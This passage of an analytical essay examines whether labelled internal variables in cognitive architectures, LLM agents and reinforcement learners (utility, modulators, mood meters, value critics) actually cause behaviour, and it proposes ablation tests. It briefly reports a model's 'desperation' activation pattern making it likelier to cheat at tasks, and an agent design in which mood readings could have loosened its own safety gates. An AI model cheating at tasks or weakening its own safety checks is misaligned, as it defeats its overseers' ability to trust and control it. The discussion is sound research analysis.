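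Earlier versions of ACT-R used the name "utility" for a different quantity, *PG* − *C*. *P* is the share of a rule's uses that ended in success, *G* is the value of the goal, usually 20 seconds, and *C* is the average time spent per use. If a rule succeeded three times and failed once, and each attempt lasted 2 seconds, its utility by the older formula is 0.75 × 20 − 2 = 13, whatever the order of the results. By the newer formula, starting from 0 with α at 0.2 and rewards of 20 for success and 0 for failure, each minus the 2 seconds spent, it is 6.6 if the failure came last and 8.6 if it came first. Each of these numbers would be used to select actions in its own version of the program, so each would pass a test of causal role. But a reader can't tell from the word "utility" whether old results count as much as new ones. The Python version of ACT-R offers six learning rules.

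A utility value can control which strategy a program chooses without explaining how people choose. In *Learning to Choose the Most Effective Strategy*, Gray, Schoelles and Sims studied the Blocks World task, in which small changes to the design led people to rely more on memory and less on looking again. ACT-R's default mechanism did not reproduce how people learned this trade-off. The researchers then tried four ways of counting a strategy's successes and failures.

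### Modulators in MicroPsi

MicroPsi, an architecture that Joscha Bach developed from the psychologist Dietrich Dörner's Psi theory, has variables that act less directly. Its agents have needs, and unmet needs produce urges that compete to become the current goal. The strength and urgency of those needs also set several modulators, which change how the agent processes everything else. Bach (2015) shows four of them in a set of lecture slides, and *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) outlines their functions:

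- Arousal is the agent's general level of activation.
- The resolution level sets how much detail the agent processes in its representations.
- The selection threshold governs whether a new urge may interrupt what the agent is doing.
- The securing rate divides attention between the environment and content that the agent generates internally.

The selection threshold is a modulator that sets the minimum amount by which a new urge must exceed the current one before the agent switches. If an agent is looking for food with an urge of 0.6 and an urge of 0.7 to repair itself arises, it switches to repairs at a threshold of 0.05 but keeps looking for food at 0.2. The threshold decides the outcome even though it contains no information about food or damage. It has no effect until two urges compete, so an experimenter who clamped it during a session without competing urges might wrongly conclude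 that it never affects behaviour.

In *A Framework for Emergent Emotions, Based on Motivation and Cognitive Modulators* (Bach, 2012), emotional behaviour emerges from the motivational system and these modulators together, and none of the modulators is itself an emotion. Anxiety, for example, might amount to high arousal, coarse resolution, a low selection threshold and frequent checking of the surroundings. An emotion meter for such an agent would need an extra rule to turn these settings into a word. The modulators would drive both the word and the behaviour, so overwriting "anxious" with "calm" on the screen would not change how the agent behaves. The word might be a useful summary, but to show what drives the agent, a designer would have to display the modulators.

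The set of modulators also changes from one agent to the next. *A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI* adapts it for agents that work in text, adding valence (how good or bad things are) and dominance from another model of emotion. It merges the securing rate into a modulator called "focus", on the grounds that self-checking is different in a text dialogue than in a body that has to look around. It keeps the division between needs, which determine what the agent pursues, and modulators, which determine how. That division is easy to enforce when fixed code reads the modulators, and harder when the agent passes them to a language model.

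### McDermott's complaint about names

In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), the computer scientist Drew McDermott attacked the habit of naming parts of a program after mental faculties. He objected that a researcher who calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND has assumed what needed proving, and may fool himself more than anyone. He suggested calling the loop G0034 and seeing whether the researcher could still persuade anyone that it understood something. *wishful mnemonics* (2023) recounts how the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell later revived that phrase, McDermott's term for names like UNDERSTAND, in a list of common fallacies about AI.

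Programs that contain only names do worst when those names are replaced with arbitrary ones. *Truly Part of You*, an essay on Read the Sequences, repeats McDermott's example of a program that represented happiness by linking a node called HAPPINESS to another called STATE-OF-MIND. When STATE-OF-MIND becomes G1073, the link looks much less like knowledge. The essay then extends the renaming to every suggestive name in the program. ACT-R's utility does well on this test. If it were renamed G0034, a reader who had never seen the word "utility" could work out from the code that G0034 is a running average of reward minus delay, and that the program fires the matching rule with the highest G0034.

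But a variable can have a causal role and still have the wrong name. If an experimenter clamps the video-game guard's "fear" above its threshold, the guard will run. That result fits the names "pain", "prudence" and "recent damage" as well as it fits "fear", because we would expect a guard with a high value of any of them to retreat. Clamping shows how the number affects behavior in the situations tested. To choose among the names, the experimenter has to find a situation where each would lead us to expect different behavior.

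One such test is to show the guard an armed enemy who has not yet attacked. Fear should rise at the sight, but this number rises only after the guard is hit, so "recent damage" is a better name. Clamping the variable can't test this because it overrides the variable's normal causes. A fair test of a label therefore has to check the variable's causes as well as its effects, and should include situations the programmer didn't have in mind when writing the rule.

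A system can also have a function that none of its variables is named for. *Artificial Emotion* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes iCub robots that sense their battery level and move less, and more cautiously, as it falls. The survey calls this "anxietylike", although no programmer had labelled anything as anxiety. The behaviour came from the threat that an empty battery posed to the robot's task. A display that searched the code for emotion words would miss this state, even though a battery gauge would show it.

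*Synthetic Emotions and Consciousness* (Borotschnig, 2025) lists what a system must do before its control counts as "emotion-like". Among other things, it must turn unmet needs into drives and affect, retrieve affect from memories of similar situations, and combine these sources. It must use the result to favour general policies such as fleeing, and turn those policies into concrete actions. Afterwards it must evaluate the outcome and store the episode. Borotschnig intends this definition to exclude a variable arbitrarily named "fear", and it would exclude the guard, which has no memory of past fights.

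The list lets an auditor check whether a label is valid. It is still a stipulation, and other theorists would define emotion differently. Borotschnig acknowledges that some reserve the word for beings with a self or with experience, and keeps the familiar words only as convenient labels. That is probably the best defence of using them, since few programmers could maintain an agent whose variables were called G0034 to G0090.

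Borotschnig also discusses agents that can read their own displays. An agent may print "fear=0.8" for its operators, but if that text returns to the agent as an input to memory or decision-making, the report becomes part of the control system. Borotschnig wants to keep the agent from representing its own states, a capacity that some theories associate with consciousness. One-way reporting is also good practice in a gauge because engineers can then redesign the display without changing the agent.

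### Theory and implementation detail

The naming problem grows when a program is also meant as a theory of the human mind. Soar, which dates from the early 1980s, is the best-known case besides ACT-R. *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (2022) defines a cognitive architecture as a software implementation of a general theory of intelligence. To get such a program to run, its author has to settle every detail the theory may leave open. Some parts of the program therefore express the theory and others are there only to make it run, but both kinds may have psychological-sounding names.

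Gall and Frühwirth's version of ACT-R contains both claims about human cognition and programming details. After the program selects a rule, it waits 50 milliseconds before firing it, and this delay is a claim about human cognition. The program also keeps a queue of coming events, in which the next search for a matching rule has a priority of −10 so that all current actions finish first. That number is a programming detail with no proposed counterpart in the brain. The programming language they used normally settles conflicts between rules by firing whichever one appears first in the text, so they had to add code to compare the rules' utilities instead.

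Cooper, Fox and colleagues (1996), in *A systematic methodology for cognitive modelling*, argued that models often mix mechanisms that have empirical support with choices made for convenience, which makes the underlying theory hard to identify. They designed a specification language, Sceptic, to separate the two, and wrote a shorter version of Soar in it. They then ran three experiments in which they changed how this version's working memory functioned. This is a sound way to test a named part, because replacing the part can show which results depend on it.

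*Soar and the case for unified theories of cognition* (1995) raises the problem of "irrelevant specification", in which a program has to settle details that don't matter to the theory. It judges Soar an impressive body of research, but ill specified as a psychological theory and unable to withstand close empirical testing. ACT-R has drawn similar complaints. Gall and Frühwirth describe its reference implementation as full of assumptions and technical artefacts that aren't part of the theory. *Understanding ACT-R* (2013), a tutorial by an outsider, objects that no single text defines the architecture completely and that important parts of the definition change from source to source without explanation.

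Allen Newell, one of Soar's creators, argued that scientists should judge an architecture as the philosopher Imre Lakatos judged research programmes. He was replying to critics who said that no experiment could refute an architecture. In Lakatos's account, researchers protect a programme's central ideas and revise the assumptions around them, and the programme is healthy as long as the revisions lead to new and successful predictions. By this standard, ACT-R's change of utility formula is a normal revision if the new formula explains more.

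*Cognitive architectures as Lakatosian research programs* (2006) found the histories of Soar and ACT-R broadly consistent with this account. *The role of falsification in the development of cognitive architectures* (Cooper, 2007) found that Soar had followed Lakatos's principles only loosely. But Cooper, who had criticized Soar, also argued that an architecture can make scientific progress without being directly falsifiable if its developers broadly follow those principles.

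Newell's defence seems reasonable for a research programme that runs for decades, but it is little help to someone reading a gauge today, who needs to know which version of the program is running and whether the displayed variable belongs to the theory. Predicting the program requires taking the priority of −10 and the typing order as seriously as utility, since all three can affect what it does, but someone who wants to learn about human choice should ignore the first two.

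### ReCoN-Ipsundrum

In *ReCoN-Ipsundrum*, Sanyal (2026) built a small agent to test separately what its sensory and emotional variables do. The design follows the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey, who proposes that sentience arose when an animal's response to a stimulus began to feed back on itself and sustain itself. Humphrey calls this loop an ipsundrum. Sanyal implements the loop to study possible indicators of consciousness and doesn't claim that the agent is conscious.

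The agent comes in three versions, which all use the same planning method and don't learn. The baseline runs on a Request Confirmation Network (ReCoN), in which small units exchange requests and confirmations. The Ipsundrum version adds the feedback loop. Ipsundrum+affect also has a "body budget", which harmful stimuli deplete and pleasant ones replenish. Valence is how close this budget is to a target, and arousal reflects the size of the prediction error and the demand on the budget.

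The loop acts on a sensory variable, *S*. Without the noise, the limits that keep values between 0 and 1, and some optional terms, a linear version of it is

*S*(*t*) = *I*(*t*) + *pE*(*t*−1) + 0.5
*X*(*t*) = *dX*(*t*−1) + (1 − *d*)*S*(*t*)
*E*(*t*) = *kX*(*t*)

*I* is the sensory input, from −1 (pleasant) to 1 (harmful). *X* is a slow-moving average of *S*, and *E* is the feedback that the next step adds to the input. The settings *p*, *d* and *k* control the loop's strength and speed. A single jolt raises *S*, which raises *X*, which raises the next *S*, so the sensation outlasts its cause.

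To choose an action, the agent simulates the consequences of each option a few steps ahead and gives it a score. In the main runs with affect, the score is

2.0*V* − 1.2*A* − 0.8*S* − 0.4|*B* − *B*₀| + other terms

where *V* is predicted valence, *A* is predicted arousal, *B* is the predicted body budget and *B*₀ is its target. The other terms reward novelty, sensory change and progress towards a goal, and penalise hazards and costly actions. The baseline sets the four weights shown to zero.

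One of Sanyal's experiments gave the agent a choice between a scenic route, with varied sensory features, and a dull one. The affect version predicted a valence of 0.91 and an arousal of 0.24 for the scenic turn, and 0.88 and 0.32 for the dull one. The scenic route's higher valence adds 2.0 × 0.03 = 0.06 to its advantage, and its lower arousal adds 1.2 × 0.08 = 0.096. Arousal contributed more to this choice, although valence has the larger weight. A dashboard would need to show each variable multiplied by its weight for a reader to see this.

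The equation also counts one quantity twice, because valence and |*B* − *B*₀| both depend on how far the budget is from its target. If valence falls by 0.1 when the budget moves 0.1 further away, the move subtracts 0.2 points through valence and another 0.04 directly. Two dials marked "valence" and "body budget" would look like separate considerations. An experimenter who disabled one variable would leave part of its influence in place through the other.

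Sanyal tested caution by forcing the agent to touch a hazard once, then removing the hazard and returning the agent to a safe cell. The program then held the agent's state fixed for 200 steps and recorded the actions the agent planned. The table shows the results alongside those of two other experiments.

| Measure | ReCoN | Ipsundrum | Ipsundrum+affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| *S* above its baseline after the hazard, summed over time | about 0 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
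| Duration of planned caution, in steps | 5 | 5 | 90 |
| Fall in summed *S* when the loop is disabled | 0 | 19.12 (20.3%) | 27.62 (27.9%) |
| Hazard contacts while crossing a grid | 14.30 | 2.45 | 0.26 |

The sensory variable *S* persisted in both versions with the loop, but only the version that used affect to score actions kept planning cautiously for long, even though its *S* persisted less than the plain Ipsundrum's. A dial for *S* would have shown a lasting sensation in both agents, although the plain Ipsundrum went straight back to planning as before. Sanyal concludes that persistence produces lingering caution only if the controller uses the internal variables to score actions.

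"Caution" here means turning. The measurement ends at the first five-step stretch in which fewer than a fifth of the planned actions are turns, which means none are. A single planned turn every five steps would therefore be enough to prolong it. The other two versions scored five steps, the minimum possible, so they showed no measurable caution, and the ratio of 90 to 5 has little meaning. The 95% confidence interval for the 90 steps is 52 to 128.

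The program also has a term that penalises moving forward when arousal is high, which Sanyal added to link arousal to avoidance. Some of the caution may therefore come from a rule written to produce it. The comparison can't show how much, because it adds valence, arousal and the body budget all at once. It also changes the input, since the versions without affect treat every pleasant stimulus as neutral. Holding arousal at its resting value after the hazard, with everything else left in place, would show whether arousal sustains the caution.

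In the lesion study, Sanyal instead cut the feedback and bypassed the slow average at the third step of a run, then added up *S* over the next 150 steps. The total fell in both versions with a loop but not in the baseline. Sanyal accepts the criticism that this test is partly circular, because persistence in this program *is* the loop, so removing the loop was bound to reduce it. The paper presents the lesion mainly as a check that the code works as intended, and puts more weight on the finding that persistence alone doesn't produce caution.

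If 19.12 is 20.3% of the total for the Ipsundrum version, about 75 remained after the lesion, which is what a variable resting at 0.5 adds up to over 150 steps. The lesion therefore seems to have returned *S* to the value at which it rests without feedback. In the hazard test, however, the excess of *S* over its baseline came to only 0.24. Unless the lesion runs used a much stronger stimulus, most of the 19.12 probably came from the feedback constantly raising *S*, and little came from the after-effect of any event. That would still show that the loop affects *S*, but it would be weaker evidence for a lingering sensation.

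The study is small, with 20 random seeds per version in simple corridors and grids, and it uses fixed settings. Sanyal calls for more seeds and for tests with other settings. Some differences may be due to chance. When the scenic route was made the less familiar one, the rate at which the versions without affect chose it rose by 0.07, but the interval, from −0.02 to 0.16, includes zero. The affect version's rate rose by only 0.01, which Sanyal reads as a stable preference.

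"Interoception" normally means sensing the state of one's own body, but Sanyal concedes that here it is bookkeeping driven by a number from the agent's external senses. The "arousal" dial might still help an operator predict when the agent will hesitate, but "recent prediction error and demand" would be a more accurate label.

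## Do the mood variables of language-model agents change what the agents do?

In ReCoN-Ipsundrum, arousal affects the agent's choices because a formula multiplies it by a fixed weight and adds the result to a score. Agents built on language models usually store the mood as a few numbers in a program outside the model. These numbers can change what the agent says only if the program turns them into text and the model uses that text.

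### From an event to a prompt

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sentipolis*, describe a full version of this pipeline. Their simulation has 25 townspeople, each played by a language model, who meet and talk over a 12-hour day. Each has a mood made of three numbers between −1 and 1, for pleasure, arousal and dominance (how far the agent feels in control). The pipeline has five steps:

1. An event changes the numbers. After each exchange in a conversation, the program adjusts both speakers' moods. It also does so when an agent "reflects", which means that the language model draws general lessons from the agent's memories and proposes a change to each number.
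2. The numbers fade towards zero as simulated time passes.
3. The program turns the numbers into emotion labels. It compares them with 264,705 clips of podcast speech, which listeners have rated on the same three scales, and takes the labels of the three closest clips.
4. The language model writes a paragraph about the agent's mood, based on those labels, the agent's personality and recent events.
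5. The paragraph goes into the prompt along with the agent's personality and memories, and the language model writes what the agent says or plans.

A designer could connect a mood meter to any of the first four steps, and it would show something different at each. In one sample conversation, a shopkeeper called Tom grumbles to John, a pharmacist, that a man he dislikes may run for mayor. Over four exchanges, the adjustments to Tom's pleasure add up to +0.50 and those to John's to −0.29. A meter can display these numbers exactly, but whether Tom would enjoy grumbling that much is a matter of opinion, because the simulation contains no independent fact to check it against.

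The fading follows a half-life of 120 minutes. If **s** is the mood and Δ*t* is the time elapsed in minutes, then

**s**(*t* + Δ*t*) = **s**(*t*) × 2^(−Δ*t*/120)

Suppose a quarrel at 9 a.m. leaves an agent's pleasure at −0.60 and nothing else changes that value except decay. Each 20-minute step of the simulation keeps 89% of it, so pleasure is −0.30 at 11 a.m., −0.15 at 1 p.m. and about −0.01 when the day ends at 8 p.m.

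The model that speaks for the agent receives a paragraph instead of the number −0.30, and two agents with the same numbers will get different paragraphs if their personalities or recent events differ. The model also receives memories of the quarrel, so it might write a cold reply even if the mood were "content". Past events can therefore affect the reply through either the mood or the memories, just as the game character D could flee because of either its fear or the threat itself. The program also stores each memory with the mood that went with it, which adds a third route. An experimenter who reset an agent's mood to zero would leave its earlier moods in its memories.

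Fu and colleagues keep mood in a separate module so that people can read and control it, and so that the module will work with any language model. They don't claim that the language model acquires emotions.

### Does the model use what it reads?

In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) put a sentence expressing happiness, sadness, fear, anger, disgust or surprise before questions from six standard tests, and gave them to three language models. Accuracy usually changed little, though it varied more on questions about social situations, where emotion is more likely to be relevant. On medical questions, they also tried three strengths of wording, such as "I am afraid", "I am very afraid" and "I am extremely afraid". The stronger wording made only a modest further difference.

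These sentences expressed the user's emotion, whereas a mood paragraph describes the character the model is playing. Accuracy is also a poor measure of mood, since a frightened person can still do arithmetic. The sentences did have some effect, since a small network that learned to pick a suitable emotion for each question improved accuracy more reliably than any fixed emotion did. But a designer can't assume that raising a meter from 30 to 90 will have a proportionate effect once the program has translated the number into words.

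A 2024 experiment by Zhang, Naradowsky and Miyao, which Fu and colleagues cite, suggests a larger effect. When the experimenters switched an agent's own emotion, about half of its decisions in group discussions changed. This resembles the swap tests used on game characters and needs the same kind of baseline. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so some decisions would change even if the experimenters ran the same prompt twice. The effect of the emotion is the share of changed decisions left after subtracting that baseline.

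The timing of mood updates also matters. In the crowd simulation in *How Affect Propagates Among LLM Agents* (Durupinar, 2026), the model receives an agent's current valence and arousal about every three seconds, along with its personality, recent memories and a description of the people nearby. In a single reply, the model sets new target values for the mood and chooses the agent's facial expression, gesture, voice and movement. The program then moves the mood halfway to the target.

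Suppose an agent has a valence of 0.4 when someone nearby starts to run. The model replies with a target of −0.8 and a scream. The program then moves valence halfway to the target, to −0.2, so a meter would show mild displeasure while the agent screams. If the next reply gives the same target, the meter moves to −0.5. The new valence can't have caused the scream, because the program set it after the model replied. It can affect only later replies. To test whether it does, an experimenter would have to overwrite it while leaving the agent's memories and surroundings unchanged.

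The answer may also depend on which language model the designer uses. Durupinar found that an agent's emotional reactions were mostly stable when she changed the wording of the prompt or the amount of randomness. But personality affected these reactions more strongly in some models than in others, and this influenced whether panic spread through the crowd. A mood display that passes a test with one model therefore needs testing again when the model changes.

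### What the Sentipolis ablations show

Fu and colleagues first compared their agents with those of an earlier system, Generative Agents, which has no explicit mood. Language models scored the conversations. With GPT-5.2 playing the agents and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judging, emotional continuity rose from 2.09 to 6.73 out of 10, and believability from 4.35 to 8.05. With the smaller GPT-4o-mini, continuity rose from 2.34 to 3.94, but believability fell from 4.78 to 3.54. They suggest that a small model may treat the mood paragraph as an instruction to exaggerate. If they are right, the paragraph affects behaviour in both cases, but a reader of the mood meter would have to know which model is playing the agents to predict the effect.

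They then removed one part of the pipeline at a time, using Kimi-K2 for the agents and Sonnet as the only judge. The table shows how each score changed. Every scale runs from 0 to 10 except social rules, which runs from −10 to 0 and penalises rude or inappropriate behaviour.

| Part removed | Continuity | Believability | Communication | Empathy | Appropriateness | Social rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
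| Mood no longer reaches memories or prompts | −1.72 | −0.11 | −0.28 | +0.50 | +0.78 | +1.50 |
| Mood no longer fades | +0.11 | −1.22 | −1.11 | +0.28 | +1.61 | +0.11 |
| Raw numbers replace the mood paragraph | −1.94 | +0.67 | +0.39 | +0.44 | +1.61 | +1.94 |
| No lookup of emotion labels | +0.29 | −1.41 | −0.76 | +0.35 | −0.18 | +0.65 |

A minus sign here means the agents did worse without the part. The original caption gives the subtraction in the opposite order, but the accompanying discussion makes sense only if the sign is read this way. The ablations probably used a different set of conversations from the main comparison, because the full system scored 8.80 for appropriateness there and a gain of 1.61 would take it past the maximum of 10.

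That set was probably small. Every figure in the first three rows is a multiple of 1/18 rounded to two decimals, and every figure in the last row is a multiple of 1/17 rounded the same way. Averaging whole-number scores over 18 and 17 cases would produce such figures. Differences of a few tenths are therefore weak evidence, but the drops in continuity of nearly two points are harder to dismiss.

The two large falls in continuity are the most informative result. Agents that received the mood as raw numbers did no better on continuity than agents that received no mood, so if the mood helped, it did so only when written as prose. But the language model writes that prose from recent events as well as emotion labels. A paragraph about a hurt and irritable shopkeeper also tells the model that there was a quarrel, so removing the paragraph removes that information along with the mood.

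To test whether the mood values themselves matter, an experimenter could keep the agent's personality and recent events but write the emotional paragraph from another agent's mood numbers, much like the placebo control for a fear meter. If continuity fell, the values would matter, but if it stayed high, the benefit would have come from the reminder or from having any emotional paragraph at all. The borrowed moods would ideally cover the other agent's whole day, so that they changed as smoothly as the agent's own. Drawing a random mood at every turn would make the agent erratic, which would lower its continuity whatever the numbers meant.

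Such an experiment would also need a different score, because none of the six scores shows whether an agent with low pleasure behaves like a person with low pleasure. Researchers could ask readers who haven't seen the meter to guess each agent's mood from the conversation, then compare the guesses with the meter's readings.

Using language models as judges is less of a problem than it may seem. The main comparison used three judges from different companies, and their rankings agreed closely, with an average correlation of 0.895. Human linguists also scored a sample. Agreement among three of them and Sonnet was 0.825, where 1 is perfect, although this figure partly reflects the linguists agreeing with one another. The judges seem to have assessed how a conversation comes across, roughly as human readers would, and so measured what Jacovi and Goldberg call plausibility.

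Fu and colleagues interpret the lower social-rules scores as a sign of realism, since people in a bad mood do break minor rules. This may be right, but they would also have counted higher scores as a success, which makes the design hard to fault. A fairer test would check whether agents are ruder when their pleasure is low.

### Springdrift

*Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) describes a program of the same name that keeps a single language-model agent running for weeks, with a permanent memory and a log of everything it does. The program calculates mood readings by applying fixed formulas to twelve signals in the agent's working records, such as failed tool calls, repeated attempts with the same tool, rejected work and the share of its budget already spent. No language model takes part in the calculation, so anyone with the logs can recompute a reading and check that the display is accurate.

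The readings are called desperation, calm, confidence, frustration and pressure, and each runs from 0 to 100. Pressure is a weighted sum of the others:

pressure = 0.45 × desperation + 0.25 × frustration + 0.15 × (100 − confidence) + 0.15 × (100 − calm)

Springdrift's output gate checks each finished reply for safety before delivery. On 5 April 2026, a bug made the gate reject everything the agent wrote, including one-word acknowledgements. Over two working cycles, the agent's desperation reading rose from 0 to 80 and its pressure reading reached 50. Its calm reading stayed at 83, so someone watching only that value would not have known that the gate was blocking every reply.

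Brady attributes the calm reading to its inertia. Calm is a moving average in which each new cycle has a weight of 15%. Its target is 85, less 20 for each gate rejection and 15 for each failed tool call. A rejection when calm is at 83 should therefore give 0.85 × 83 + 0.15 × 65 = 80.3, and a second should give about 78. The slow average explains a small fall, but not an unchanged reading. Perhaps the formula for calm doesn't count rejections by the output gate, which are listed as a separate signal and raise desperation directly.

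Brady considers the difference between high desperation and steady calm useful because it distinguishes a sudden fault from a long decline. That is a fair reason to have both dials, provided the operator knows that "calm" means something like "few problems over the past several cycles", although the name suggests a description of the present.

The label "desperation" has a similar weakness. The agent's replies were fine and the gate was broken, so the reading correctly signalled a fault but described it as a state of the agent. A label such as "blocked work" would have pointed the operator towards the gate. Brady also reports a 23-day deployment in which the safety gates rejected a quarter of the items they checked, partly because Brady was still adjusting them. A desperation dial based on the gates' decisions would reflect the operator's tuning as well as the agent's difficulties.

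Brady chose the name because researchers at Anthropic had found emotion-like patterns in a model's activations, including one for desperation that made the model more likely to cheat at tasks. Springdrift has no access to activations, so it relies on the assumption that the same states leave traces in what the agent does. Brady calls this an extrapolation. He also notes that the readings stay normal if the agent is under internal pressure but its tools work and its replies pass the gates, which is when a warning would be most valuable.

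The readings can influence the agent only through its prompt, where they appear as a single line in every cycle. The agent also has a list of seven optional responses, such as reducing the scope of the task, asking the operator for help or doing nothing. In an earlier design, the readings could also adjust the thresholds of the safety gates. Brady sensibly removed that connection because an agent under pressure might have loosened its own safety checks. As a result, the readings affect what the agent does only if the language model responds to the line in its prompt.

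Nobody has tested whether the mood line changes what the agent does. During the April episode, the agent wrote in its log that the gate was rejecting sensible replies, but it may have worked this out from the rejections themselves. Brady did notice changes when he added the larger block of status information that contains the mood line. Before that, the agent gave the same generic greetings at any hour and didn't refer to earlier work when a session resumed. These changes suggest that the model uses some of the block, such as the clock, but they are weak evidence that it uses the mood line. All the evidence comes from one agent with one operator, and Brady states that he ran no ablations. A simple ablation would be to show the agent readings from another day and see whether it still asks for help or narrows its tasks at the same moments.

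### Emotion labels for performance measures

*Internal Emotional Intelligence in AI Systems* (2025), a concept paper without peer review, goes further than Springdrift in that its emotion labels can trigger changes in the computation by fixed rules. It proposes an "I-Center", a component that monitors a system's performance and expresses it as an emotion. The demonstration program does numerical integration (calculating the area under a curve) and shows an emoji with a label such as "Happy/Content" or "Anxious/Frustrated".

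Valence depends mostly on confidence and speed. Arousal is the largest of several stress values, plus a random number between −0.1 and 0.1 to make the emotion seem natural. The "Anxious/Frustrated" label requires valence below −0.5 and arousal above 0.7. Any answer over 100 counts as a stress of 0.7. If valence is low enough and no other stress is larger, the random number alone decides whether the label appears, so repeating the same calculation will produce the label about half the time.

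The label can also wrongly indicate stress when the work is easy. The area under a flat line of height 50 and length 3 is 150, which is simple to compute and correct, but the program counts the large answer as a source of stress. A large answer may be a useful warning in some applications, but "unusually large result" would convey it better than a worried face.

When the label is "Anxious/Frustrated", the program lowers its precision and requires more confidence, but only if its raw confidence is also below 0.3. Confidence already makes up half of valence, so the label may add little to the decision. Removing the label from the rule while keeping the confidence threshold would show how much it adds. The program also prints its confidence and speed next to the emoji, so users can check the emoji against more specific information.

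The paper also proposes letting the user's emotions affect the system's own. For example, a user's frustration might shift the display from "calm" to "worried". This could make the system seem more sympathetic, but users could then no longer tell from the display whether the calculation was going badly. The paper recommends user studies but does not report any.

Commercial displays can be harder to assess. Convai, a platform for building AI characters, offers developers an emotion wheel with coloured segments that light up for joy, anger, trust, fear and other emotions. *State Of Mind*, Convai's documentation page for the wheel, says that the display changes with the context, tone and content of the conversation, and that it helps developers understand how a character "is responding internally". The page doesn't explain how the platform calculates the emotions or whether they influence what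 the character says.

Several designs would fit that description. The emotions might go into the prompt before the character replies, a separate program might classify each reply afterward, or the model might produce the reply and the emotions together. Convai recommends changing a character's personality traits and watching how its emotional patterns change. That is a reasonable way to tune a character, but it can't distinguish these designs, because personality could affect the replies and the wheel separately. A developer would need to set the wheel to "rage" by hand and see whether the next reply became angrier.

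### Components that an agent can do without

Even a carefully built component may make no difference during the period in which it is tested. In *Where Reliability Lives*, Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden (2026) removed parts from the minds of agents in a simulated mining settlement. They compared the full design with six reduced versions, running each three times for seven simulated days. The agents follow fixed rules and don't use a language model, which makes the effects easier to trace.

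Removing the agents' sleep phase, which consolidates their beliefs, had no measurable effect. Removing their "predictive frames", which compare expectations with events, eliminated the error signal the frames are meant to produce but didn't change how the agents acted in a quiet week. A dashboard could have shown sleep quality or prediction error throughout the week without showing anything the agents needed. By contrast, removing the gate that controls which observations become lasting beliefs raised the average number of stored beliefs from 817 to 44,021 and reduced the number of successful actions from 16.7 to 5.7.

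Sleep did affect what the agents did when they had speculative material to process. It generated 17 to 19 hypotheses per run, and in each run an agent acted on the false hypothesis that some ore it had already delivered still needed hauling. The agent tried to haul the ore more than 800 times over the week, and the simulation rejected every attempt. Agents without sleep did not form this belief.

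Another variable that has no effect on action is the weight of each belief, which a designer might display as the strength of the agent's conviction. The rules for choosing actions use a belief's content but not its weight. Marsden and colleagues planted the same falsehood in two groups of agents, at a weight of 0.6 in one and 0.8 in the other. The first group made an average of about 890 futile attempts per run and the second about 920, a difference well within the variation between runs. A third group distrusted the source, rejected the claim and made no futile attempts. Trust in the source therefore affected what the agents did by determining whether they accepted the claim.

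Reading the decision rules would have shown that the weight was idle, but it can also make information that affects the agents' actions look irrelevant. When two agents wanted the same resource, the simulation gave some groups a specific reason for each refusal and others a generic failure message. No decision rule used these reasons, yet the groups that received them completed 16 actions in every run, while those with generic messages completed 24. Marsden and colleagues could not explain the difference.

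In the same settlement, a health gauge improved while the system got worse. An automated tribunal judged who or what had caused collapses in the mine, using records of earlier readings to tell a sudden alarm from one that had been sounding for some time. When the researchers removed half of those records, false accusations rose from 4 to 39 out of 102 verdicts. The tribunal still reached as many verdicts as before, and the gauge, which indicated whether its verdicts had sufficient grounds, improved. The fault was visible in a counter attached to the mechanism itself, where the number of sudden alarms the tribunal recognised fell from 35 to zero.

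## What does a reward or value gauge show?

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, a program scores the result with a number called the reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Designers could connect a "reward" dial on such an agent to any of several quantities, which often differ. The dial still seems simpler than a mood meter, because reward is a number in the program.

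### Four quantities

In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for touching a coin. Nothing else earns anything. Four quantities might go by the name "reward" here:

- The reward just received is 0 at every step until the character touches the coin.
- The value, *V*(*s*), is the total reward the agent can expect from its present state *s* onwards, with later rewards counting for less.
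- The prediction error is how much better or worse the last step turned out than the agent's value estimate implied.
- The designer's true goal is whatever the designer wanted the agent to achieve, and the program doesn't store it anywhere.

The prediction error for a step from state *s* to state *s*′ is

δ = *r* + γ*V*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*)

where *r* is the reward for that step and γ is the discount, the factor by which a reward shrinks for each step of delay. Suppose the character stands before a pit, where *V*(*s*) = 2.0, and jumps to a place where *V*(*s*′) = 3.0. With a reward of 0 and a discount of 0.9, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 3.0 − 2.0 = 0.7. The jump went better than expected although it earned nothing. Learning then moves *V*(*s*) part of the way towards 2.7, much as ACT-R updates a rule's utility.

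The dials differ even more when the character touches the coin. If the agent has learned to predict the reward perfectly, the value one step before is 10. Touching the coin gives a reward of 10 and ends the level, so the next value is 0 and the error is 10 + 0 − 10 = 0. The reward dial jumps to its maximum, the error dial doesn't move, and the value dial drops to zero, which someone watching only that dial might mistake for the character's death.

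None of these dials shows the designer's goal. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out that reward functions often mix what people want with their beliefs about how to get it. A school that wants pupils to learn might reward a tutoring program for each exercise a pupil finishes. The reward dial would accurately show how many exercises they finished even if they learned nothing.

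### Deleting the critic

Whether a value estimate affects behaviour depends on the algorithm. PPO, a widely used training method, is an actor-critic method, in which an "actor" chooses actions and a "critic" estimates value. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes the actor as learning to optimise the critic's value function. In the simplest actor-critic methods, a positive prediction error makes the action just taken more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely.

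After training, a PPO agent uses only the actor to choose its actions. If an engineer deleted the critic, the agent would take exactly the same actions, as long as any random choices came out the same way. Like the number on the mail icon, the value dial therefore responds to the same events as the agent's behaviour but doesn't produce that behaviour.

The critic does affect what the system learns during training. If an experimenter clamped it at 2.0 everywhere, the jump over the pit would have an error of 0 + 0.9 × 2.0 − 2.0 = −0.2, so training would discourage the jump instead of encouraging it.

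The actor and critic are often two outputs of one network, so training the critic also changes layers that the actor uses. Deleting the critic's output after training still changes no action, but learning to predict value has helped to shape the actor, and the shared layers may contain information about value that the actor relies on. The deletion test rules out the displayed number as a cause of the finished agent's actions, but it doesn't rule out that this information affects them.

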